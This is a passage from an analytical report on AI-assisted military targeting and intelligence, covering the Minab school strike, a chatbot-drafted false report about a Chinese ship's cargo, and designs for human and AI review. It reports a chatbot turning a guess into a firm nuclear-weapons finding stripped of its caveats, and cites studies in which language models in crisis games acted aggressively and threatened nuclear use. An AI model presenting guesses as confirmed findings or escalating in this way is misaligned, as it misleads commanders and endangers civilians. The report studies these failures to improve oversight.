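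The decisive problem may have been that senior commanders were unwilling to act on the warnings. They had the authority to remove the site or postpone the strike but, if CNN's sources are right, used it to bypass the warnings instead. Better evidence would have helped only if it had been specific enough to change their minds. A note identifying the site as a school might have done that, though a general alert about old data did not.

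### Would it have happened without AI?

Both the wrong label and the failure to pass on the analyst's note could have happened without AI. Very similar errors led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when no AI was involved. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Three Chinese citizens died. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because there were too few staff.

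US forces could well have bombed the school without Maven, but perhaps not that morning. If Maven allowed ten times as many first-day strikes, as CSIS estimates, then without it the Minab building might have had to rank among the first 100 targets, rather than the first 1,000, to be hit that day. It could have ranked that high because Iran's navy was a high priority in this war, but that is far from certain for one building in a compound.

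Iran had ordered its schools to close that morning, so a strike the next day would still have destroyed the school, but the classrooms would probably have been empty. A slower campaign would also have given staff longer to find the website or the 2019 note. These are reasons to think AI made the deaths more likely, even though it did not create the error. Neither would apply if commanders had put this compound at the top of a much shorter list.

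AI could also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have averted it, and software can do both for thousands of entries. Under the reported pre-strike procedure, software could compare images, but only after a person had noticed something unusual. Running that comparison on every old entry first would have drawn attention to the new walls and entrances even if no reviewer had suspected a change.

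Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

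## Intelligence reports drafted with chatbots

The school in Minab had been mislabeled for years when the war began. In spring 2026, during the same war, a chatbot helped create a new error that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

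The analyst responsible worked at US Special Operations Command and had intelligence from its Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods on board. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of what followed. The analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

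Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Only two people said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and only two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials then looked into the report more closely, found that AI had helped to write it and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

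### Gaps in the account

All of CNN's sources are anonymous. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not specify its destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that an official told CNN a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added, so the difference may be small. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. No public account explains who ordered the late check, what made them suspicious or how long it took.

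Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine this incident and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

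It is also not known whether the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest (a hallucination) or read a real item correctly but misjudged what it was for (a context misreading). Several news outlets call the error a hallucination, but CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", fits both. A reader can catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but has to know enough about industrial equipment to see that a misjudged item is harmless.

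### How a guess becomes a finding

An invented cargo illustrates how a report can lose its context.

| Stage | Text | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Twelve vacuum pumps, addressed to a trading company | |
| Chatbot's answer | Pumps of this type can be used to enrich uranium, so the cargo may be linked to a nuclear weapons programme | That food packers and chip factories buy the same pumps |
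| Finished report | The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme | The word "may", the pumps and the manifest |

The chatbot's answer is already misleading, but a careful reader could still question it because it mentions the pumps and expresses some uncertainty. The finished report leaves out both. A program asked to turn notes into a crisp report may drop a qualification because the official format calls for short, direct statements. Analysts can also drop qualifications when they write reports themselves, and tired ones often do. But an analyst who writes the sentence has to choose between "may be" and "is", while one who only skims a finished draft may never notice the change.

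Combining sources can also make a guess seem better supported than it is. Suppose an intercepted call revealed the ship's route but nothing about its cargo. If the report cites signals intelligence without explaining what the intercept contained, commanders may assume that somebody overheard a conversation about nuclear parts, when the claim about the pumps is only a guess.

Military decision-makers are also used to treating documents in this format as reliable. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Before chatbots, a well-organised report in the right format was weak evidence that a trained person had spent time on it. AI can produce the same format in seconds, so the format no longer indicates how much work went into the content.

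Once a report circulates, other analysts can cite it, and a chatbot that searches the same databases can retrieve it. A second report that drew on the first would then seem to confirm it. To withdraw a claim in the first report, staff would have to find every later document that relied on it.

### What US analytic standards require

US intelligence agencies already have rules against most of these losses. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain uncertainties, consider alternative explanations and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires references that let readers trace a statement to its source documents.

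Directive 203 also ties words to probabilities. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent. An analyst's *confidence* is separate and depends on how good the evidence is. If two in every 100 shipments of such vacuum pumps went to a weapons programme, and nothing else were known about this ship, the analyst would correctly write that there is "almost no chance" the pumps are for nuclear weapons. "Consistent with a nuclear weapons programme" would also be true, but far more alarming.

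The circulated report is not public, so outsiders cannot check how closely it followed these rules. The rules may not have applied in full, because both directives cover analytic products and the document could have been a different type of report. Still, a link from "nuclear components" to the manifest would have given readers a good chance of finding the error before any aircraft took off.

A chatbot's draft can also meet the standards in form only. The chatbot can add "moderate confidence", a paragraph on alternatives and a list of references to a conclusion that the references don't support. A supervisor who checks only that each required element is present would approve the report. To catch the error, someone has to open the references and check whether they support the conclusion. CNN reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures,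 with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

A chatbot asked about an ambiguous cargo should sometimes answer that the evidence is inconclusive. The firm Artificial Analysis tests something related in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because the rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, a model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 60 wrongly and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 60 percent, although only 6 percent of the questions got a wrong answer. A second model that answers 300 correctly, answers 70 wrongly and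 declines 630 has a rate of 10 percent, although it gives 10 more wrong answers than the first.

When the available evidence cannot answer a question, a model's knowledge does not help, and its tendency to guess matters much more. If the same rates applied to 100 such questions, the first model would give 60 invented answers and the second 10. The purpose of an ambiguous item on a manifest may well be such a question. An intelligence service that chooses a model only by how many questions it answers correctly could therefore choose one that is excellent on ordinary questions but dangerous on obscure ones.

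However, a model's rate on the benchmark may not carry over to intelligence work. The benchmark tests a model on facts it either knows or doesn't, while the analyst gave the chatbot documents to interpret. A model that rarely invents facts could still misjudge what a pump is for. Nobody outside the government knows which model the analyst used, and newer ones may do better or worse at this task.

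### Language models in analysis and crises

Analysts can still check anything they suspect is a guess, but recent studies suggest that chatbots make people less inclined to check. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton, a US business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". This resembles the automation bias found in older experiments with cockpit aids, although those aids give only a short instruction, while a chatbot also supplies an argument.

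A Princeton study described in the same article found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people who already had a theory much as confirming evidence would, making them more confident but bringing them "no closer to the truth". An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be nuclear might therefore get an answer that strengthens a suspicion without testing it. It would be safer to ask what else the cargo could be, or to leave out the suspicion. CNN does not report how the analyst worded the question.

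Neither study tested intelligence officers with access to classified sources. Professional training may help, as it perhaps did for the West Point cadets who identified aircraft. But the article also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need for rare exceptions.

Other researchers have used language models to simulate whole crises. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with the models of the time in a fictional US-China conflict. The models agreed with the experts on much, but could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did, which suggests that the models were poor at simulating particular people. *AI on the battlefield* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in a more recent study from King's College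 London, chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons.

These games have little bearing on the case of the Chinese ship, because nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot recommended boarding it. Models that play a national leader in a game also receive different instructions from models that advise one. The results matter more if a staff uses the same model to assess a threat and to propose a response. An exaggerated threat assessment and an aggressive plan would then seem to support each other, even though both came from the same model. A reviewer who corrected only the plan would leave the exaggerated assessment in place.

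### The case for using them

Human analysts also mistake ordinary goods for weapons parts. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for uranium centrifuges. Experts at the US Energy Department thought rockets were more likely, and after the invasion investigators concluded that the experts were right. A fair comparison would count the false reports analysts write with and without AI, but no agency has published such figures.

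The volume of material is still a good reason to use language models. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of US analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available information and answers follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's technology chief, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. It is sensible to consider the models' suggestions and then check them.

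Finding overlooked records is probably the most valuable use. According to The Decoder, AI is supposed to close the gaps between systems that let the 2019 note about the Minab school go unread. A language model could search analysts' notes for any that contradict an entry in the target database, even if the wording differs. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 entries and only five of them are wrong. At ten minutes each, a person could read all 50 notes in a little over eight hours and prevent five wrong strikes. The 45 false alarms would take up seven and a half of those hours but wouldn't harm anyone.

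The model would be just as unreliable in this role as in the ship incident, but a person would read the original note before anything happened. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, unlike a false conclusion in a finished report. The main danger is a missed contradiction, because staff may take the absence of a flag as proof that an entry is correct.

A model could also check a draft by looking up the source cited for each sentence and marking any claim that the source does not support. Such a check might have caught "is carrying components" if the manifest listed only pumps. A second model could repeat the first one's misreading, so a person would still have to judge the doubtful cases, but would have less to read.

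It is less certain whether analysts use the time saved for checking. They reportedly face growing pressure to send out reports faster with AI. The journalist Katrina Manson estimated that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, 2026). She warned that this increase was eroding the ability to cross-check.

### Why this operation stopped

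Human review worked in this case, but only after the analyst and the commanders who first accepted the report had missed the error. At least one later official had the *skill* to recognise it, and the officials had the *authority and willingness* to halt an operation with aircraft in the air, which is harder than rejecting a proposal on paper.

They also had time, because ships move slowly and a boarding takes preparation. A delay of an hour or two would probably have done little harm. But the same check would have been easier, and just as effective, on the day the report arrived.

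It is less clear whether the officials had independent evidence. If they only compared the report with the intelligence about the manifest, they were checking it against the same data the chatbot had used. That can be enough to catch a wrong inference from correct data. In Minab, however, the record was wrong, and rereading it would have confirmed the mistake. A reviewer therefore needs to trace a claim to its source and find out whether the source is still accurate.

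The high stakes probably helped too. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to an armed conflict between two nuclear powers, which gave officials a strong reason to check the report carefully. A similar claim about an Iranian warehouse would have been one entry among thousands. This case is therefore weak evidence that officials would catch an equally bad report about an ordinary target.

The case is also very weak evidence of how many false reports get through. Officials would be expected to catch one false report if analysts had circulated two and officials caught half of such errors, but also if analysts had circulated 20 and officials caught 5 percent, leaving 19 unnoticed. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before but gave no number.

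Many other false reports might never be discovered. If US forces had boarded the ship, they would have opened the containers and found out what was inside. But a false report can also have less visible effects, such as adding a warehouse to the target database or a sailor's name to a watch list, and nobody may ever look at the evidence again.

An agency could estimate how many errors went unnoticed by having two teams separately check the same sample of old AI-assisted reports against their sources. Suppose the first team finds ten false reports and the second finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it catches about 40 percent of false reports. Its eight would then be 40 percent of the total, so the sample would contain about 20 false reports, six of which neither team found. The estimate would be too low if both teams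 tended to miss the same false reports, such as those that match a false manifest.

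## Building a review that catches misread context

An agency can judge how bad its review is by estimating how many false reports slipped through, but it still has to improve the review. Armed forces have published almost no tests of better review procedures on their own targeting staff, so most of the experimental numbers come from hospitals and laboratories. These numbers are more useful for comparing review designs than for predicting what share of errors a review would catch in war.

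### Old facts, warnings and blocks

The most useful addition to the nomination record a reviewer receives would be a line showing who last established the site's function, when and how. The entry's date can't provide this, because it can change whenever another system copies the record. For the former barracks that is now a school, the line would read "barracks, last observed 2012", and the 2019 entry would appear as a copy. For the warehouse, the line would separate what sensors recorded (heavy trucks at night) from what the software inferred (ammunition), and show that nobody has seen the cargo.

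At Minab, officers reportedly made the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking them against current imagery, according to Just Security. Better labelling might have led them to check, but it is tedious to produce, and nobody knows who last checked many of the old records.

Showing a date also doesn't make anyone act on it. Commanders bypassed the warnings before the Iran war, and hospitals have long had the same problem. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of computer alerts about drug safety.

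Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on a dangerous drug combination in a trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. The block appeared when a clinician ordered a certain antibiotic for a patient on a blood thinner. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 percent of these cases, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

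A block on stale targets could work similarly. If nobody had confirmed a site's function within, say, the past 12 months, the software would keep it off the strike list until someone added new evidence. If 600 of 1,000 planned targets were overdue and each took 20 minutes to refresh, the work would take 200 hours, or a working week for five people. Staff could manage that if they started early, but would struggle if they left it until the night before.

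Requiring a more senior signature is a weaker safeguard. The Turkish news site Harici, relaying CNN, reports that a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list, and it was senior officers who bypassed the warnings. Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab, so a real block would have shortened the first day's list. A commander who has promised an overwhelming opening attack will look for a way around the block.

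The block on out-of-date entries has at least two weaknesses. Troops under fire cannot wait for new imagery, so the block needs an exception for them, and commanders may stretch that exception to cover targets that could wait. Staff can also renew the date without checking the target. The Minab building had already been reviewed several times without anyone correcting its entry. The software should therefore require dated evidence for each renewal, such as a recent image with a note on what it shows, and not accept a click on "confirmed".

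### No-strike lists and public maps

Software should check a target's coordinates against a list of protected sites. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without it. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that the crew sent headquarters the target's coordinates about a minute before firing, and that nobody there realised they matched the hospital's. Software could have found the match in less than a second, though the match would have helped only if somebody could then stop the attack in time.

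A register protects only the places that somebody has entered, but public maps can fill some of the gaps. They would have shown the school in Minab. They also contain closed schools and misplaced pins, which take staff time to check, and an enemy could list a command post as a clinic. A match should therefore hold the strike and start an investigation, but not automatically remove the target from the list. If there is no match, that proves little, because public maps are unlikely to show that an aid agency rented a warehouse last month. Staff would also need a stored copy of the maps, because searching for a site online could reveal their interest in it.

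### Judging the site before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees "ammunition store" first will tend to look for signs of ammunition. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to prevent this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or click to request it. Participants who had to take these extra steps were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw it straight away with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that staff will press to have such steps removed.

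A later experiment, reported in *Who Goes First?* (2022), is less encouraging. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

For targeting, that may still be a good trade-off, because doubting a real ammunition store usually causes only a delay, while mistaking the warehouse for one kills people. The stubbornness also doesn't matter much if the procedure automatically sends every disagreement to a second person.

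Even with the label hidden, an analyst who receives a site from a targeting system knows that something about it looked suspicious. Staff could mix each nominated building with four ordinary ones of the same type, much as police place a suspect in a line-up. If the analyst identifies all five warehouses in a set as ammunition stores, the images are not enough to settle whether the nominated one is. Analysts would have to examine five times as many buildings, so this check suits a random sample or doubtful cases better than every nomination.

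### A second reviewer who looks elsewhere

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. The FBI's reviewers knew what their colleague had concluded, and all the experts compared the same two prints, which were very similar. Hiding the first conclusion would have removed some of the pressure to agree, but the reviewers would still have been comparing two prints that looked alike.

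A second reviewer of a nomination should therefore have to add at least one fact that doesn't come from the data behind it. For the warehouse, this could be the lease, an answer from the humanitarian liaison office or a week of daytime images. For a man whose phone resembles a militant's, it could be evidence of who carries the phone now. Most of the added time is spent waiting, since a request may take ten minutes to write and a day to answer.

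The method fails when two sources share an origin and reviewers don't know it. An allied intelligence service might confirm that the building is a barracks because it once received the same database entry. This is another reason to keep each fact's origin in the record. Some targets have only one source, particularly in places where a force has no people on the ground. Then the commander has to decide whether the remaining doubt is large enough to treat the person or building as civilian.

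### Explanations and confidence scores

Explaining a bad recommendation did not clearly help reviewers spot it in one study of clinicians, though many developers hope it will. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American clinicians, whose diagnoses were 73 percent accurate without help. Some then worked with a deliberately biased model that, for instance, relied on a patient's age to diagnose pneumonia, and accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, which could have revealed that it was using the wrong part of the image, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two declines was small enough to be chance.

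Explanations work better when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help across five experiments. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. People can easily check a highlighted route against the maze, but a reviewer given a sentence such as "traffic pattern consistent with ammunition deliveries" has nothing to check it against.

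For the warehouse, a list of missing evidence (no image of the cargo, no tenant on record, no intercepted call about ammunition) would be more helpful than an argument. A language model could write the list, but it might omit an item that its analysis had also left out. Staff could prevent some omissions by deciding in advance which questions to ask about each type of target.

The screen should attach each confidence score to its own claim, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a 0.97 for "trucks" for the score for "ammunition store". The score for a building's purpose should come from tests in the current war, and the screen should show how many cases those tests covered. If there have been no such tests, it is safer to show no number. Even a good score can anchor a reviewer, so it should appear only after the reviewer has written down a first judgement.

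### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into real X-ray images and recording how many the screeners find. A targeting staff could test its reviewers the same way, by inserting nominations it knows to be wrong. This is the most direct way to find out whether the other measures work, and it requires no access to enemy territory.

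Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many reviewers catch. If reviewers stop 12 out of 20, their measured catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If they stop 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. A staff with 500 nominations a day could plant ten errors a day and reach 200 in 20 days. This would add about three hours of review a day if each takes 20 minutes.

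Planting errors might also counteract reviewers' tendency to miss rare ones. If five of the 500 real nominations are wrong, planting ten more wrong ones triples the number reviewers encounter. Promptly telling reviewers which planted errors they missed would give them feedback on their mistakes instead of repeated confirmation that everything was fine. Nobody has published a test of this with targeting staff.

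A planted nomination that reviewers miss must never become a strike, so the software that plans missions has to reject its coordinates even if every human approves it. Staff may also learn to recognise the fakes. The fakes can also be too easy to catch, since reviewers who notice a mosque labelled as a radar station may still miss a school labelled as the barracks it used to be. The best fakes are based on a force's own past mistakes, with the details changed. An auditor should also count how many correct nominations the staff reject.

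### No more nominations than people can check

Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems currently serve mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. With a cap, the commander would instead first decide how much checking each nomination needs, then let through only as many as the staff can handle. For example, ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day and need 40 minutes per nomination can check 120 a day.

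This review would not necessarily cripple a large campaign. By O'Connor's figures, the attack on Iran hit 13,000 targets in the first month. At 40 minutes each, that is about 8,700 hours of review, or 36 people working eight hours every day. Reviewing the first 1,000 targets in a single day would have taken 83 people, but four could have done it over the 21 working days before the war. Planners knew of many of those sites years in advance. The real need would be greater, because the calculation leaves out rejected nominations and time spent waiting for answers, but this is a small staff compared with the forces involved.

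Software can help reviewers decide which nominations need the most scrutiny. Lång and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach in a Swedish breast screening trial with 80,000 women. In one group, an AI scored each mammogram, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI group required 44 percent less reading, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the gain did not come only from dividing their time better.

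Hospitals can find out later which cancers they missed, but there is much less feedback for training a score that estimates the risk of misreading a target. The warehouse would probably get a low score because it looks like a plain ammunition store. A random sample of low-scoring nominations should therefore go to full review.

If a cap counts each compound as one target, staff can also evade it by listing ten buildings together. This could hide an error like the one in Minab, where outdated data still labelled the school as part of the naval base next door. The cap should count every building that a weapon is meant to hit.

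### People who can stop a strike

Civilian-harm specialists study who lives, works and shelters around a target. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes the 2022 US plan for reducing civilian harm, which called for real-time maps of where civilians were and a thorough analysis of risks before an attack. Specialists joined attack planning and some strike teams in the Middle East and Africa, and officials told the Daily Herald that commanders welcomed them. The specialists address a failure that more image analysis cannot fix, because they may know how aid convoys travel or whom to call about a lease.

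The evidence for their effect is mostly the judgement of people who worked with them. Central Command's leaders wrote to Hegseth's staff that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to Defense One (2026). Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, that cutting this work increased the risk to US personnel and mission success. These officials had reason to defend a programme they had helped to build, but commanders would have little reason to praise a safeguard that only slowed them down.

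Such people are hard to find. Fifteen parts of the department reported difficulty hiring qualified staff. None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by the end of September 2025, and the cuts had begun by then. Senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) that Hegseth had removed the specialists from the teams that develop targets.

Restoring the posts would not by itself restore a check, because a specialist who can only advise depends on the commander's willingness to listen. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former official at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, as saying that the centre had little or no influence on operations. One current defence official doubted that even a fully staffed centre could have withstood Hegseth's deputies.

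A stronger arrangement would let the specialist place a hold on a strike. The strike would then wait until the specialist lifted the hold or a commander one level higher overrode it with a written reason. The specialist's career should not depend on the officer whose strike is on hold. Holds would cause some needless delays, and an enemy might escape during one. The arrangement would also fail if nobody sent the specialist the nominations that looked ordinary.

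Analysts need a similar power, because they are often the first to see that a record is wrong. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. If the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 had been able to freeze the entry, somebody would have had to resolve the concern before anyone could add the building to a strike list.

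Putting one target on hold does not prevent the same fault from affecting the next one. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Stopping a whole campaign because of one error would be a large military sacrifice. It would be much easier to justify pausing only the targets that rely on the same database and have not been recently confirmed.

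### AI as a checker

Software can do much of the checking, and for a list of 1,000 old entries it may be the only way to finish in time. OpenAI researchers tested this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) by training a language model to criticise code that another model had written. On naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

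That result is encouraging, and current models are far more capable. But the critic reads code that contains the bug, while there is no sign of the flour in any of the data the targeting software has about the warehouse.

The US military has begun to use AI for civilian-harm work too. The Intercept reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a prototype assistant that analyses data on civilians in an area, and that it cut assessment time by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Savings like that could let staffs do assessments they now skip. The reported result doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

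A second AI is also less independent than it looks, partly because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Shared data can do even more damage than similar training. Suppose reviewers have missed 40 wrong nominations, and an AI checker catches 60 percent of the errors its data could reveal. If it has separate sources for all 40, it stops 24 and misses 16. If 30 of the 40 come from a target database that the checker also relies on, it can detect only the other ten. It stops six of those, and 34 strikes on wrong targets go ahead. At Minab, a checker that compared the nomination with the target database would have found that they matched.

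Such a checker would be safest if it could place a hold on a nomination but never clear one. False alarms would then take up time, but misses would leave the human review unchanged only if reviewers kept checking unflagged nominations as carefully as before.

### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near potential targets. Central Command has also strengthened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

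These changes fit the reported causes well. According to Torpey, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new review function has already found some anomalies. No published figures show how many it found, or how many led staff to remove a target. An anomaly could be as serious as another school or as minor as a misspelt street name. To judge the function, an auditor would need to know how many flags it raised and how many were correct, and would need an estimate of how many errors it missed.

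Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Suppose Maven flags a former barracks and an analyst confirms that the building is now a clinic. The commander removes it from today's list, but the database still lists it as a barracks, and another staff using another system may nominate it next month. The 2019 note about Minab failed in the same way, because the information did not get from the person who knew into the record that others used. Every confirmed flag should therefore freeze the database entry until the agency that owns the entry corrects it.

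It is also unclear how much the people who redesigned the procedure know about the original failure. In July, Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike. Nothing published suggests that Maven now blocks stale targets instead of flagging them, so a commander in a hurry may still be able to strike one.

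### One nomination, two reviews

The flour warehouse can serve as a test, using invented times and events. Suppose the software nominates it at 8 am for a strike at 2 am the next morning.

| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 8:00. The analyst sees "ammunition store" and a score of 0.97, studies the night images and agrees (3 minutes) | 8:00. The analyst gets the images without the label and writes "guarded storage, contents unknown" (15 minutes) |
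| Record | Nobody asks where the label came from | 8:15. The screen shows that the software inferred ammunition from traffic and that nobody has seen the cargo (4 minutes) |
| Lists and maps | 8:03. The no-strike list has no entry (1 minute) | 8:19. Neither the no-strike list nor the public maps have an entry (1 minute) |
| Second person | 8:04. A lawyer reads the folder and confirms that an ammunition store is a lawful target (3 minutes) | 8:20. A second reviewer asks the humanitarian liaison office who rents the building. The lease arrives at 1:40 pm (25 minutes of work) |
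| Power to stop | None used | 1:45 pm. A civilian-harm specialist places a hold (5 minutes) |
| Commander | 8:07. Approves it as one of 40 targets (1 minute) | 1:50 pm. Removes it from the list (5 minutes) |
| Staff time | 8 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Outcome | The strike kills 14 civilians and burns the town's flour. The assessment records a destroyed ammunition store | No strike. Staff add the warehouse to the no-strike list and correct the target database |

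Ten reviewers working eight hours could put 600 nominations through the weak review or 87 through the strong one. The strong review used more staff time, but it would not have delayed this strike even if the building had been full of shells, because the answer came 12 hours before the aircraft were due.

The outcome depended on the lease, and there might not have been one. If a small local charity had borrowed the building from a farmer, the liaison office would have replied that it knew of no tenant. The second reviewer could then have asked for daytime surveillance, but it might have shown only trucks and guards until Friday, when families collect their flour. The specialist would have had to decide how long to delay the strike when the only reason to wait was one analyst's note that the contents were unknown.

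## Measuring whether civilian harm falls

Casualty counts don't include strikes that a review prevented. If the lease arrives in time and the commander takes the warehouse off the list, 14 people survive, but no record shows that the review saved them. To find out whether a review works, an armed force has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the review.

### Harm per strike, total harm and harm avoided

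In this invented example, a force carried out 100 strikes last year without AI and killed 40 civilians. This year, software nominates the targets and people approve them, and the force carries out 300 strikes and kills 90 civilians. The fighting has also moved into a city. Analysts estimate that last year's staff, working without AI, would have killed 120 civilians there, and that 200 would have died if nobody had checked the software's nominations.

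| Measure | Compared with | This year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per strike | 0.4 last year | 0.3 | A quarter lower |
| Total deaths | 40 last year | 90 | More than doubled |
| Deaths compared with no AI | 120 (estimate) | 90 | 30 fewer |
| Deaths compared with AI and no human approval | 200 (estimate) | 90 | 110 fewer |

A military spokesperson could truthfully quote the first row, and a critic could do the same with the second. The last two rows come closest to showing whether AI and human approval reduce harm, but they depend on estimates of events that never happened. If the fighting had moved into the desert instead, the old staff might have killed only 20 civilians. In that case the software would have caused 70 more deaths, although the first two rows would be the same.

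Some analysts instead use the share of strikes that harm at least one civilian. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, recommend that forces monitor this rate as well as the number of civilians harmed. They caution that the rate also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians, so a rise does not necessarily mean that a force has become careless.

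### Somalia before and after Maven

The only public before-and-after figures for a military AI system in use come from Somalia, where Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the first two rows.

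| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
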